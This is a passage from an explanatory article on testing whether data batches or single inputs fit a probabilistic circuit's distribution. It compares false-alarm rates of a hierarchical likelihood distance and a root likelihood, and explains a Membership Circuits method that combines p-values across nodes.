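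| Source of familiar batches | Batch size | Hierarchical likelihood distance | Root likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 1,000 | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Real data | 100 | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Real data | 1,000 | 17.8% | 44.6% |

Larger batches make the problem worse because they reduce random variation but not the circuit's error. Suppose the circuit's expected log-density is wrong by 0.05 standard deviations. If a test flags batches whose average is too high or too low, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate would be 8% with batches of 100, 35% with batches of 1,000 and almost 100% with batches of 10,000. The test correctly detects that the data don't follow the circuit's distribution, but these are false alarms because the developer wants to detect a change in the source of the data.

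On images of digits, the false alarm rate depended heavily on how well the model fit the data. With MNIST reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the distance falsely flagged 17.8% of real batches of 1,000. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, it flagged 82.3%, and the root likelihood flagged 88.8%. The full-size circuit had learned the digits poorly, and its samples looked fragmented and noisy. But with batches of ten full-size digits, the distance detected 99.6% of unfamiliar batches and flagged only 6.6% of familiar ones. A developer who can't improve the model can therefore limit the batch size, provided the shift is large enough to detect in a small batch.

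Another solution is to set the threshold with real held-out batches, as the original typicality test does. This allows for the model's error but may make very small shifts harder to detect. Bhumika K and colleagues used no held-out data for any method in their experiments, so the typicality test used the circuit's own samples as its reference. Its false-alarm rate of 75.3% on real tabular batches of 1,000 is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with its usual calibration. Testing without held-out data is most useful when, for example, a hospital can share a trained circuit but not its patients' records.

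### Membership Circuits

The distance over many nodes fails for single inputs, but *Membership Circuits*, by Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues, uses a trained circuit's internal structure to test whether a single input belongs to the circuit's distribution. They presented the work in July 2026 at a hypothesis-testing workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. Bhumika K and colleagues describe the test as combining p-values from the nodes, from the bottom up, into a single value at the root.

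Such a calculation can use standard rules for combining p-values. At a normal leaf, the p-value can be the probability of a value at least as far from the mean. At a product node with two independent children, Fisher's rule gives t(1 − log t), where t is the product of their p-values. Using t itself would exaggerate the evidence, because the product of two ordinary p-values is often small. At a sum node, an input is suspicious only if it fits none of the components, so the largest of their p-values is a safe choice.

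We can apply these rules to the two-feature circuit we worked through by hand earlier, whose components are centred at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 3).

| Point | Best-fitting component | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | All three equally | 0.09 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) or (3, 3) | 0.02 |
| (20, 20) | (3, 3) | Practically 0 |

At the 5% level, this test flags both the unusual combination (3, 0) and the extreme point (20, 20), which the likelihood ratio in the earlier example missed. Unlike a density, the p-value can be interpreted directly, without a calibration set. But under these rules, an input at the exact centre of every leaf would get a p-value of 1, even in a circuit with 784 features whose real inputs never fall there, so the test could still accept simple, artificial images as in-distribution.

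Wittelsbach and colleagues report that their method computes multivariate p-values exactly and efficiently, with formal guarantees for the test of membership. Like the hierarchical likelihood distance, these p-values are based on the circuit's distribution, so a badly fitted circuit could reject familiar inputs. Wittelsbach and colleagues also report that Membership Circuits can detect when the learned circuit does not fit the original dataset, which would let a developer find the problem before relying on the alarms.
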